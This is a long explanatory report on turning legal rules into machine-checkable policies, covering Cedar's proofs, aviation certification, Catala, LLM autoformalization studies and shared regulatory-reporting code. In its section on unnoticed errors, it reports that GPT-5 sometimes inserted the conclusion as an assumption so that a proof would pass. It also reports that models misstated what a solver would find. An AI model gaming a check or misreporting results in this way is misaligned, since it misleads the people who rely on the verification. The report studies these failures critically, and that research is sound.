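In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe a compact model of Cedar that they wrote in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that the model denies by default and gives `forbid` priority, whatever the order of the rules, and that evaluation always finishes. They also proved that if Cedar's validator accepts a policy, no request that fits the schema can cause a type error. At the hospital, a missing `entireChart` therefore can't make Cedar skip Rule 2, provided the gateway rejects calls that don't fit the schema.

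The engine that makes real decisions is a separate Rust program, about nine times as long as the model. Disselkoen and colleagues did not prove it correct, because they judged that the tools for verifying Rust were not yet good enough. Instead, they run the program and the model on millions of random inputs every day and investigate any disagreement.

Work on the proofs turned up four bugs in the validator, and random testing turned up 21 more in various parts of Cedar. A few of the 21 were in the model itself. For example, it wrongly rejected one valid way of writing an internet address. Random testing also missed some bugs. The validator ran forever on certain inputs, and the team noticed only when it tried to prove that the validator always finishes. The Rust program also mishandled the `in` operator, which policies use to test whether a user belongs to a group, and the random inputs never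 triggered the error. Someone relying on Cedar should therefore treat its design as proved and its engine as very thoroughly tested.

The same is true of the analysis tools. Torlak proved in Lean that if an analysis reports no counterexample then none exists, and that any counterexample it reports is genuine. The proofs for the underlying framework took 505 hours, and modeling and verifying five analyses then took one more working day. AWS's production service uses a Rust translation of this code, which AWS tests daily against the Lean version. AWS employees did most of this work, but that matters less than it usually would because the code and proofs are public. An assessor can recheck the proofs in Lean and run the hospital's containment check on the Lean version.

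### Proof in aircraft certification

Aviation regulators have already had to decide how much credit a proof about software deserves. Companies usually certify the software on commercial aircraft by following DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011. Its predecessor, DO-178B, relied heavily on testing. A company that wanted to submit a proof instead had to convince the certification authority on its own, according to the slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). DO-178C came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which allows proof to replace some tests. Under *AC 20-115D*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, DO-178C is an acceptable means of compliance, and applicants should satisfy DO-333's objectives where they apply.

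Airbus had obtained permission to use proofs before this. Moy and Ledinot (2013) describe its method, unit proof, in *Testing or Formal Verification*. An engineer writes in logic what each function must compute from its inputs. Once the function is written, a tool tries to prove that the code meets this requirement for every input. Airbus has used unit proof in place of some tests for critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. The article, whose authors include an Airbus engineer, reports that unit proof took less effort overall than the tests it replaced.

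DO-333 sets conditions on the evidence. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from a company that sells verification tools, explains that the analysis should be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. Developers must also know, understand and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send. They generally also have to qualify any tool that produces evidence, which means showing that it is dependable. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that few formal-methods tools had been qualified before NASA commissioned a study of the process in 2014. If a regulator applied the same conditions to the hospital, Torlak's theorems would provide much of the evidence for soundness. The hospital would still have to justify the assumptions listed above and find some way to qualify the solver.

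Even when the proof succeeds, Airbus still tests how the parts of the program work together, how fast they run and how they behave on the hardware. Its engineers analyze the compiler's output, because the proof is about the source code but the aircraft runs the compiled program. They also read the code to find sections that can never run, and review the formal requirements by hand to make sure they accurately specify each output for every condition.

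Companies were slow to use the new supplement, DO-333. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system to show applicants and authorities what the evidence could look like. But Moy (2017) reported that five years after DO-333 was adopted, no certification project had acknowledged using it, and attributed this to a lack of consensus on how to apply it. The best evidence that regulators will accept proofs is therefore Airbus's earlier agreement with its certification authorities. A hospital regulator that wanted to accept proofs about policies would probably have to publish worked examples as well as a rule allowing such proofs.

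The aviation authorities accepted proof that software meets its written requirements, but engineers had to determine by other means whether those requirements were the right ones. According to Moy and Ledinot, formal methods can't detect every missing requirement, and errors found in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code. DO-333 calls for developers to show that the requirements specify an output for every input, but this would reveal very little about a Cedar policy, because default deny gives every request a decision, including the kinds of request that the hospital's lawyers forgot to cover.

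The hospital's containment proof has the same limit, because its boundary is only the lawyers' reading of "minimum necessary". Vatsa and colleagues likewise certify a policy against a plan that a reviewer has approved, not against what the organization intended.

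## Translating legal duties into rules a machine can check

Someone has to turn the lawyers' interpretation of "minimum necessary" into rules a machine can check, without changing its meaning. "Encoding" refers to both this work and the resulting policy.

### From regulation to approved policy

The work has six steps: choosing the provisions, fixing the vocabulary, writing the conditions and exceptions, settling silences, testing and approving.

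The hospital's team would choose sections 164.502(b) and 164.514(d) first. But these rely on definitions elsewhere in the regulation, and other sections restrict the same disclosures. Section 164.508, for example, generally requires the patient's authorization before a hospital gives an insurer psychotherapy notes, even for payment. If the team never looks at that section, nothing in the finished policy will show that the authorization requirement is missing.

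In Cedar, the schema defines the vocabulary that policies use. Vatsa and colleagues show why this vocabulary matters with an example from AutoCedar, their system for writing Cedar policies with a language model. A musician wants her band members to be able to download her new album. If the schema gives each user a role such as "band member", members of any band can download it. In the actual run, the model linked each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members, so only members of her band can download the album. Later checks could not have caught the mistake in the first version, because they all use the same vocabulary. The hospital would make the same mistake if it recorded that a patient is insured but not by whom.

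Conditions are easiest to review if the team writes them one sentence of the regulation at a time. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses a template that separates when a provision applies, what counts as complying with it, and how it affects other provisions. The system also checks who, what, when and where for each condition. In one Korean case, an agency outsourced work on facial images in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. The law requires that people can look up these details at any time, so the sixteen-month gap was a violation. A model reading the case as plain text found that the agency had complied because it had disclosed the details.

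The regulation doesn't answer every question. A note from March, when the insurer covered the patient, may summarize treatment from the year before, when it did not. The regulation doesn't specifically address such notes, and "reasonably necessary" is too vague to settle the matter. AutoCedar helps find one kind of gap by computing two limits for each action. The floor is the set of requests that the policy must allow, and the ceiling is the set that it may allow. The two are the same if the source document lists every permitted case. Otherwise, the document leaves open whether to allow requests that are within the ceiling but not the floor. When it is unclear whether the list is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to decide. This is a legal decision, so the hospital should record who made it and why.

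The lawyers write test requests and the answers they expect, ideally before seeing the policy. Whoever approves the policy should see each rule next to the sentence it came from. AutoCedar logs the link between each rule and its source sentence, and a correction withdraws approval only from the parts it affects. The hospital will want a log like this when the amended Privacy Rule takes effect in January 2027.

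### Exceptions that defeat general rules

Regulations often state a general rule and then make exceptions to it. The minimum necessary rule covers disclosures in general, and a later paragraph exempts disclosures for treatment. In ordinary logic, "every disclosure must be limited" and "disclosures for treatment need not be limited" contradict each other as soon as a cardiologist requests a chart to treat a patient. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, avoids the contradiction by letting a general rule hold unless there is a reason to the contrary, such as an exception.

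Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, built this idea into a programming language for laws that amount to calculations, such as tax and benefit rules. A simplified Catala definition looks like this:

⟨exceptions | condition :- result⟩

The program evaluates it in order:

1. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses that exception's result.
2. If two or more apply, it stops and reports a conflict.
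3. If none applies, it checks the condition. If the condition is true, it uses the general result, and otherwise the definition gives no answer.

One of the team's examples is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code. Someone who sells their main home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from taxable income, and a married couple filing jointly can exclude up to $500,000 if they meet further conditions:

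limit = ⟨ ⟨ | qualifying joint return :- $500,000⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩

The program applies the general limit of $250,000 to a single seller, who doesn't qualify for the exception. For a qualifying couple, it applies the exception and never reaches the general rule. Exceptions have the same form as general rules, so they can have exceptions too. This keeps the code in the same order as the statute and lets a lawyer check it one paragraph at a time. When the team encoded the rules for French family benefits, it found a bug in the official implementation.

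Cedar has only one level of this structure. Nothing defeats a `forbid`, so an exception to a prohibition has to go into its `unless` clause, as in the hospital's Rule 2. Longer chains have to be flattened by hand. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, use an invented statute on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a license. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not on orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless. Flattened, an applicant meets the requirement if:

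(500 hours and a license) or (60 or over and not orbital) or (1,000 hours)

The formula is correct, but it no longer shows which clause is an exception to which, so anyone who amends it later has to work that out again. Cedar also doesn't report conflicts as Catala does, because `forbid` always overrides `permit`. That is a sensible default for a gate, but it can hide a conflict that the lawyers should have resolved.

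### How far people differ

Programmers can disagree even about how to encode a speed limit. Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013), in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would issue tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A programmer has to decide whether ten minutes of speeding is one violation or several hundred, and whether to allow any tolerance. Results varied less, but did not become uniform, in a subgroup that worked from a specification that had been through legal review.

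Those programmers had no legal training. *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code* (Witt, Huggins, Governatori and colleagues, 2021) reports a two-week experiment in which legally trained participants encoded provisions of Australia's Copyright Act 1968. Their rules became significantly more similar when they agreed on the key terms before coding separately. They still made different choices, which the researchers attributed mainly to the complexity of statutory interpretation, different levels of detail and the coding language. The team's later article, *Encoding Legislation* (2023), distinguishes coding validation, which checks that the rules follow the coding language's conventions, from legal alignment, which brings them closer to the meaning a court would give the statute. Coding validation made the participants' rules more alike, but problems such as ambiguous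 syntax and references between provisions still needed legal judgement.

If two coders agree on the vocabulary together, they remove a source of accidental differences, but any mistake in the vocabulary ends up in both coders' work.

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had two annotators judge whether clauses from nondisclosure agreements logically guaranteed various statements. The annotators agreed 81 percent of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed from the text or needed an extra assumption. For example, one clause lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". It seems to follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but that assumes the agreement states the purpose. Lawyers make such assumptions all the time, but anyone encoding the clause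 has to write them down.

### How well models write access rules

How much to trust a policy drafted by a language model depends on the kind of text the model worked from. An access rule specifies who may do what to which record. It usually comes from an organization's own requirements, whose terms mostly correspond to things in its software. A statute is harder to translate because it has definitions in other sections, chains of exceptions and words that courts have to interpret. A model's success with access rules is therefore weak evidence that it can translate statutes correctly.

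The strongest results are on access rules. Vatsa and colleagues built 200 test cases from structured specifications. A fixed program compiled each specification into a reference policy, and a language model rewrote it in plain English. They then tested how well AutoCedar, and the same model without AutoCedar, could recover the policy from the English when given the correct vocabulary. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 for the model alone.

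AutoCedar does better because it settles what the policy must mean before the model writes it. A person or another model reviews and approves small conditions one at a time. Ordinary software then combines the approved conditions into a plan made up of floors (what the policy must allow) and ceilings (the most it may allow). The model writes a policy, and Cedar's solver checks it against the plan. If the check fails, the model receives a counterexample and an indication of whether to tighten or loosen the policy, but it can't change the plan.

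Three of the 22 failures were runs that never finished. In the other 19, the policy satisfied its plan, but the plan was wrong. AutoCedar's final check could not catch these errors because it only compares the policy with the plan. In 17 of the 19, the plan required the policy to allow something that the reference denied. For compliance, this is worse than denying too much, because default deny offers no protection against a `permit` that is too broad.

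The English in these cases was more explicit than real requirements usually are, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers. They also tested both methods on three sets of real requirements, for which each method had to create its own vocabulary. For one set, which describes a health-care application called iTrust, AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 181 of 208 test requests, and its policy decided 179 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 189 but decided only 51 of those correctly, because its vocabulary was too general to preserve the distinctions the rules depended on.

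*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the hospital's. The team's system turned a synthetic policy of 88 rules for medical-records agents into Cedar. Cedar's tools checked the form of the result, and a second model judged its meaning. The team then replayed old agent runs through the new policy. In one set of non-hostile tasks, the Cedar policy blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

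Mondl and colleagues take the high block rate as a sign that their policy covers more of the 88 rules than earlier handwritten guardrails, which covered 23. They may be right, since the rules that blocked most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change. But a policy that blocked every change would have scored 86 out of 86. A high block rate can result from encoding strict rules faithfully or from encoding them too strictly. Telling which happened requires comparing the Cedar rules with the original 88, or checking whether the blocked actions broke any of the original rules.

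### How well models encode statutes

Statutes rarely have a reference encoding to compare a new one with. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a check that doesn't need one. A model encodes a legal rule in logic. A separate call, given only the logic, translates it back into English, and a third call encodes that English. A solver then checks whether the two encodings are equivalent. If they aren't, a model tries to identify which of the three translations went wrong and repair it, up to three times.

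They tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. The table shows how many rules passed when the same model did all the work:

| | Passed at first | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

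Much of the increase after repair came from fixing the test rather than the encoding that a gate would use. In the traffic runs, Claude attributed the fault to that original encoding in only a quarter of its diagnoses. The other repairs changed the English version or the second encoding and left the original unchanged.

One of the authors also compared 25 of the encodings with the law, without knowing which had passed the round trip. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had a detail wrong. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a failed round trip is often a false alarm.

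An encoding can also pass and still be wrong. If the first encoding drops a condition, the English version will probably lack it too, and so will the second encoding, so the two will match. The experiment also skipped some of the hardest work, because Amrollahi and colleagues supplied a vocabulary that they had sketched by hand and expanded with a model, and they encoded each rule without the other sections it might refer to. Some of the rules that could not be repaired were exceptions. The model would translate an exception back as a positive statement, which gave the second encoding the opposite meaning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so these pass rates are probably out of date, but even with a better model, the method would not compare the encoding with the statute.

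### Chains of exceptions

A firm could avoid encoding a statute by giving it to a model and asking the model to decide each case. Simpson and colleagues tested this on their spacecraft statute, among others. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right. The team repeated the seven failures ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped. One applicant was 59, with 1,000 flight hours and no license. The third route exempts this person, but the model answered "ineligible" every time.

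In April the team ran the test again with the same prompt and model names. Opus 4.6 improved to 67 correct answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Neither change was announced. A firm that had validated Opus in March would have been relying on different behavior a month later, whereas an encoded rule gives the same answers until somebody edits it.

The paper also reports that the team's own rule engine scored 100 percent, which is close to automatic because the benchmark takes its correct answers from the rules that the engine runs. All three authors work for the company that makes the engine. A fairer test used 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside benchmark of legal questions. One model helped to write the rules from each task's description, another extracted the facts from each case, and the engine applied the rules. This method got 94.8 percent of the cases right, significantly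 more than any of the three models tested on their own. On the six tasks the team picked at random, though, its lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance. The advantage was clearest on tasks that required combining several conditions.

### Errors that nobody notices

An encoding error does more harm when the program still runs, because someone will fix an error that crashes it. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) describes asking the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to encode four toy statements. Three of the results ran without error but had the wrong meaning. Wiles accepted all three at the time and discovered the mistakes only when he was preparing the paper.

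One statement was that if a manager is obliged to do something, the manager's secretary must write it down. GPT-4's code never checked whether the person was a manager. The model had written a test for this, with a comment that nobody should have an obligation because "Dave is not a manager", but the code produced an obligation anyway. Neither the model nor Wiles compared the output with the comment. Wiles also wrote rules for a robot guard dog, and in that case the rules were right but the tests were wrong. GPT-4 is old and current models make fewer mistakes like this, but tests still only help if someone reads the results.

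Newer models make subtler errors. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on logic problems rather than statutes or access rules. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 encoded "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a second model acting as judge missed the error. When the task was to encode a problem first and then prove the conclusion, GPT-5 sometimes went back and added the conclusion as an assumption. Comparing the encoding before and after the proof reveals the added assumption. This is a good reason to fix the boundary before a model starts writing the policy.

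Models can also be wrong about what a solver would find. Wang and colleagues asked five models to encode contract clauses and predict the solver's answer. Every model sometimes claimed a definite result when the solver found that the clause didn't settle the question, in 15.3 percent of cases for the best model and 52.5 percent for the worst. Some encodings also added obligations that weren't in the contract. An assessor should therefore run the solver rather than rely on a model's prediction.

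### What each remedy catches

Reviewing small units, translating in a circle, writing expert test cases and having two teams encode independently all catch some errors. The table applies them to five mistakes that the hospital could make:

| Mistake | Small reviewed units | Round trip | Expert test cases | Two independent encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody encodes the section on psychotherapy notes | No | No | If a case includes such notes | If each team chooses its own provisions |
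| The vocabulary doesn't record which insurer covers the patient | If the reviewer examines the vocabulary | No | If a case has the wrong insurer | If each team defines its own vocabulary |
| A rule lacks one of its date conditions | Usually | Sometimes | If a case turns on that date | Usually |
| Two rules are right separately but wrong together | Not without a solver | No | If a case triggers both | Usually |
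| Everyone misreads "payment" in the same way | No | No | No | No |

The round trip performs worst, but it is the cheapest because it needs no lawyer, so it makes sense for choosing which rules a lawyer should review first. Small units make the lawyer's job manageable and work best for catching errors within a single sentence.

Test cases can find almost any mistake that somebody anticipated. Simpson and colleagues recommend testing ordinary cases, edge cases and chains of exceptions, and rerunning every test whenever the rules change, but they acknowledge that a suite is limited by the scenarios the experts think of. The expected answers also have to come from the law. For one set of 56 citizenship cases, the team computed the answers from the same formula that it had encoded. A solicitor had approved the formula, but any error in it would also have appeared in the expected answers. Pairs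 of nearly identical requests with different answers are particularly useful, such as a request for notes from the last day of coverage and one for notes from the day after.

Having two teams encode the policy independently takes the most work, but it is probably worth it for a policy like the hospital's. If both teams write Cedar policies over compatible vocabularies, a solver can compare them and return a specific request on which they disagree. The lawyers then only have to decide that request, which is much easier than reading two policies side by side. The teams should choose their provisions and draft their vocabularies separately before reconciling them. If both teams use the same model, it is likely to make the same mistake twice, which would defeat much of the purpose. People can also repeat a model's mistake, as the NOMOS team did with cabin upgrades.

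None of the four remedies helps when everyone misreads the law in the same way. The hospital's lawyers, its reviewers and its second team may all have learned the same interpretation of "payment" from the same training course, so someone outside the hospital has to check the encoding. If the industry agreed on one encoding, a regulator could examine that instead of hundreds.

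## Who decides what the encoded rule means: lessons from regulatory reporting

Financial regulators and banks have been trying for a decade to encode rules in a form that the whole industry can share. Their work is part of RegTech, a broad term for technology that helps firms comply with regulation or helps regulators supervise them. The part most relevant here is regulatory reporting, which requires banks to regularly send regulators data on their loans, trades and capital. Each bank normally interprets the reporting rules itself and builds its own software to produce the reports. If someone published the rules as code, every bank could run the same code, but someone would still have to decide how to interpret the rules and take responsibility for errors in the code.

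### The UK pilots

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) first explored the idea in November 2016 at a hackathon, which it calls a TechSprint. At a second TechSprint a year later, run with the Bank of England, participants turned a few reporting instructions into code that pulled data from a simulated firm's systems. The two regulators then started a project called Digital Regulatory Reporting. The project ran two pilots with banks, from June to December 2018 and from February to October 2019, according to the FCA's *Digital regulatory reporting* page.

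One of the rules in the first pilot says that no more than 15 percent of the mortgages a lender sells may exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income:

(mortgages above 4.5 × income) ÷ (all mortgages sold) ≤ 0.15

To code this formula, the programmer still needs to know which period to count and what to include in a couple's income. Suppose a lender sells 200 mortgages, and 29 are clearly above the limit. Two more are above it only if the programmer leaves out one partner's bonus. The lender's share is 14.5 percent with the bonuses included and 15.5 percent without them, so whether the lender passes depends on a choice the formula doesn't specify.

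In the pilot, subject experts and engineers wrote such rules in JavaScript and ran them on invented data. According to the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report*, even instructions meant to be unambiguous often lacked the detail that code needs, so a person had to add assumptions. Better definitions help, but every definition uses terms that need definitions too. The team concluded that in theory no definition can be completely unambiguous.

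The second pilot examined whether shared code would be worth the money. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment*, published in January 2020, estimates that a large firm spent an average of £450,000 a year on running its mortgage reporting and £700,000 a year on changing it, not counting technology. The team expected shared code to save such a firm 30 to 40 percent, or roughly £350,000 to £460,000 a year. But the central platform would cost about £5.3 million to set up and £3 million a year to run, so covering the running costs alone would take the savings of seven to nine large firms. The team judged that the project's viability for mortgages alone was likely to be low, and that firms would benefit sooner if it also covered two other areas of reporting.

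The assessment names inconsistent interpretation as one of the biggest causes of cost, but interpretation made up only about 15 percent of what the firms it surveyed spent on mortgage reporting, while about two thirds went on preparing data and producing reports. Shared code saves much less if every firm still describes its data in its own way. The team therefore drafted a common data model, which reduced the 860 definitions in ten mortgage reports to 160, although no firm had yet used it for live reporting.

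No existing product met all of the team's requirements for publishing rules as code. Ideally, a lawyer or compliance officer could verify that the code matched the written rule, and the code would not tie firms to one technology. Plain JavaScript would have tied them to one, as would some commercial products that used proprietary standards.

### Whether the code would be law

Each firm is currently responsible for interpreting the reporting rules. The FCA pilot report warns that if one central organization interpreted them for every firm, the code's legal status and liability for mistakes in it would be unclear, and it does not resolve either question. The later FCA assessment suggests that regulators may be best placed to write the code, because only they can change a rule before publishing it. If they write the code and the text together, they can fix an ambiguity as soon as a programmer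 finds it. The assessment adds that this might require changes to the law on how regulators write reporting instructions. Both documents give the views of the project team, not those of the two regulators, so the pilots produced no official answer.

The assessment allows for regulators to publish the code alongside the text or to replace the text with the code. If the code replaces the text, the code is the law, so the second premise of the A, S, L argument (S ⊆ L) holds by definition for that rule. Any bugs also become law, and the regulator may need a long amendment process to remove them. If the text remains in force, a court can still read it differently from the code, so the second premise is as uncertain as before.

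The regulators took neither route. They commissioned a review from the consultancy PA Consulting, which recommended that firms keep generating their own reports and that the regulators build a dictionary of precisely defined terms before committing to a technology for executable rules. In their response, the FCA and the Bank said they had been working on data collection separately since early 2020. They published a joint plan for improving it in 2021. According to the Bank of England's *Transforming Data Collection*, the work by 2024 consisted mainly of dropping unneeded reports, clarifying definitions and improving the systems that firms use to submit data. The FCA was still exploring an automated version of its rulebook, with reporting instructions in code as a possible long-term result.

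### How ISDA turns an interpretation into code

The derivatives industry went further without waiting for regulators. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Firms report their derivatives trades to trade repositories, companies that collect the data for regulators. Four firms in the second UK pilot's survey spent about six times as much on this reporting as large lenders spent on mortgage reporting, partly because UK firms reported to an average of seven jurisdictions. Shared code could therefore save them more money, and it faced fewer obstacles because the industry already had widely used data standards.

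The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade association with over 1,000 member institutions, publishes reporting code that is also called Digital Regulatory Reporting. The code takes in trades described in the Common Domain Model, an open standard for representing financial products and trades. An interpretation becomes code in several steps:

1. Someone raises a question or proposes a change on GitHub, a website for developing software.
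2. A working group, open to anyone with a legitimate interest, discusses it at a fortnightly meeting. Under ISDA's *DRR Working Group Terms of Reference* (2026), the group tries to reach a majority-based consensus but doesn't have the final say. If it can't agree, the chair can postpone the question or pass it to a steering group, which is open by invitation only.
3. Programmers write the agreed interpretation as a rule for filling in one field of a report. They link the rule to the regulation, guidance or best practice behind it.
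4. Software generates executable code from these rules, and developers test it on sample trades.

A majority of the industry can agree on a reading that a court would reject. Participants also have an incentive to favor readings that are cheap to implement, although they want to avoid penalties too, and regulators can inspect the result.

An assessor would want to know why the group chose each reading. In October 2026 ISDA launched an AI tool for this. ISDA had announced in March that the tool would use working group minutes to show when and why the group made each coding choice (ISDA 2026). The hospital would need a similar history for its policy on patient records, especially for questions that the regulation leaves open. The tool could misreport the minutes, so an assessor should still read them when a choice matters.

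ISDA released the first version in November 2022 for new rules from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. By June 2026 the code covered nine sets of rules: two from the US and one each from Canada, the EU, the UK, Japan, Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong. ISDA has committed to supporting 14 in total, including Switzerland's and several more from the EU and UK.

Few firms use the code. *Industry Perspectives on the ISDA DRR*, which ISDA (2025) produced with the consultancy Capgemini, lists four users: JP Morgan, BNP Paribas, Japan Securities Clearing Corporation and Banque Pictet. Another 15 firms were running trials. In March 2026 the London Stock Exchange Group added the code to its trade-processing platform, TradeAgent, which could bring it to firms that would not install it themselves (ISDA, 2026).

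In interviews with ISDA and Capgemini, some early adopters said they had cut costs by up to 50 percent, and one said it had reused 92 percent of its existing code to implement Canada's new rules. These figures may not be typical.

The firms still do some of the legal work themselves. Their lawyers sign off on ISDA's interpretations, and their compliance staff look for places where the firm reads a rule differently. Some firms run the code alongside their own systems and investigate any difference in the reports. This resembles having two teams encode a policy independently, provided the firm wrote its own version without copying ISDA's reading.

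### Ontario and South Africa

The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) is reviewing ISDA's code for Canada's current reporting specifications and working with ISDA to encode the next version, published on August 11, 2026 as version 2.0 of the Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Derivatives Data Technical Manual* (2026). According to ISDA, they aim to finish both in time for user testing, which they expect to start in mid-April 2027. A regulator's review is better evidence that the code matches what the regulator wants than agreement among most of the industry. But the review is still in progress, and ISDA's description of it doesn't mention legal protection for firms that use the code.

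The OSC has a separate project to publish its rules in machine-readable form, with labels for the parts of each rule. These labels would make the rules easier to search and analyze but would not by themselves produce a report. In its response, *OSC Consultation* (2026), ISDA asked which version would take precedence if the human-readable and machine-readable texts conflicted. It also urged the OSC to publish its reporting requirements as executable code, so that firms would no longer need an industry interpretation.

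According to the lawyer Gregory Hogan, the OSC has emphasized that the dataset would not replace the authoritative legal texts (*Canadian Regulators' Responses To Recent Technological Innovations*, 2026). This answers ISDA's question in principle, but Hogan expects the dataset to have a lot of practical influence anyway. Whoever builds it has to decide on scope, exceptions and cross-references. Many firms will see the result before any lawyer has analyzed the rule, and their compliance officers may never look for a reading other than the one their software displays.

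In South Africa, a trade repository called Strate intends to publish the rules for the country's planned derivatives reporting as ISDA code. Strate is the only repository licensed for that reporting. ISDA describes this as the first time anyone will have published such rules as executable code before reporting begins. Reporting has not yet started, so there are no results. Strate's August 2025 technical specification makes the code optional for firms.

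Strate's code will probably have great practical authority because Strate will receive the reports, but this doesn't give it legal authority. If the code and the regulation conflict, a firm could file a report that the repository accepts but the regulator considers wrong.

### Who answers for a mistake

Mistakes have different consequences depending on who wrote the encoding:

| Author | Who answers to the regulator | Whose reports are wrong | Who can fix the encoding |
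|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | The firm | That firm's | The firm |
| Industry body | Each firm that used the code | Every user's | The industry body, once its members agree |
| Regulator | Unsettled | Every user's | The regulator, perhaps only by formal amendment |

An industry body can interpret a rule for a firm, but the firm still has the duty to report. ISDA advertises a substantially lower risk of penalties, which is plausible because many errors come from firms that misread a rule on their own, but this is not a promise to pay the penalties. Firms have to accept ISDA's license before they use the code (ISDA (2023)), and a firm that wanted to recover a fine from ISDA would have to start with the license terms.

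A firm that ran a regulator's own code would have a strong argument against a penalty for a mistake in that code, and lawmakers could turn that argument into a formal protection. The firm would still answer for the data it put in, because correct code will report the wrong counterparty if the firm has recorded the wrong one. Even with ISDA's code, each firm has to translate its internal records into the Common Domain Model and add reference data from sources it chooses (ISDA's *Implementation*).

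### One mistake everywhere

A shared encoding removes inconsistencies between firms, but those inconsistencies are one way of noticing mistakes. Suppose 100 firms encode a field independently, and each has a 5 percent chance of misreading it. On average five firms get it wrong, and the chance that all of them get it right is only 0.6 percent. If they all use one encoding with the same 5 percent chance of error, the expected number of wrong firms is still five, but the chance that none are wrong is 95 percent and the chance that all 100 are wrong is 5 percent.

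In some jurisdictions both parties to a trade have to report it, so their reports can be compared. If firms write their encodings separately and 5 percent of them misread the field, exactly one party misreads it in 9.5 percent of pairs (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), and the mismatch prompts someone to investigate. If both parties use the same faulty code, their reports agree. ISDA lists fewer mismatches among the benefits of its code. That is a benefit if the code is right, but mismatches would also disappear if every firm made the same mistake.

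The comparison slightly understates the case for shared code, because 100 firms together can check one encoding far more carefully than each could check its own. The error rate should be well below 5 percent. One correction fixes the code for every firm, but each may then have to correct its past reports. An error in a gate could cause irreversible harm. If a shared policy let hospitals release too much information to insurers, hundreds would have made unlawful disclosures before anyone corrected the rule, and they could not take the information back.

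Shared code therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on it. A regulator could encode a sample of the rules itself, or have specialists work out by hand the correct reports for a set of difficult trades. Firms that run ISDA's code alongside their own systems also provide such a check, but it will end if they retire those systems to save money.

### Accepted reports can be wrong

Firms often measure their reporting by the acknowledgement rate, the percentage of submissions that the repository or regulator acknowledges. In the interviews by ISDA and Capgemini, one bank had a rate of 100 percent under Singapore's rules, and another had 98.2 percent under the EU's. These high rates don't show that the reports were correct.

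A repository can check that a report has the required fields, that the values are in the right format and that they are consistent with one another, but it doesn't normally have the firm's books. If a firm reports a $10 million trade as $100 million, the wrong figure is still a valid amount. An unusual amount might raise suspicion, but the Bank of England points out that whether data are plausible depends on economic conditions and wider market moves. For that reason, it rejected the idea of a tool that would let firms assess plausibility before they submit.

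The acknowledgement rate also leaves out trades that the firm never reported. If a firm wrongly decides that 1,000 of its trades are outside the rules, its rate can still be 100 percent. Similarly, a log of allowed and blocked calls would not show that an agent had ignored patients' requests. To find missing reports, someone has to start from the firm's own trade records. According to A-Team Insight, Canada's revised rules require firms to reconcile their books and records with what they reported.

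A trade repository's acceptance of a report could become weaker evidence of compliance as shared code spreads. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which runs a large repository, intends to use ISDA's code to validate what its clients submit. This should catch firms that depart from ISDA's interpretation of the rule. But if that interpretation is wrong, the repository will accept the incorrect reports of firms that use the same code. It might even reject reports from a firm that reads the rule correctly.

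### Why fields are easier to encode than conduct

According to Lexpert's *Securities regulatory authorities amend CSA Derivatives Data Technical Manual*, the Canadian manual gives a definition, a format and a set of allowable values for each data element. The regulator has therefore done much of the encoding before a programmer starts. Many of the terms also have international standards, such as a unique identifier for each company. By contrast, the regulation on patient records has no list of allowable values for "reasonable efforts" or "minimum necessary".

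Reporting also usually concerns facts the firm already has, such as the price and date of a trade, and the firm can correct a wrong report later. A gate has to allow or block an action before it happens, sometimes based on a purpose that only the requester knows.

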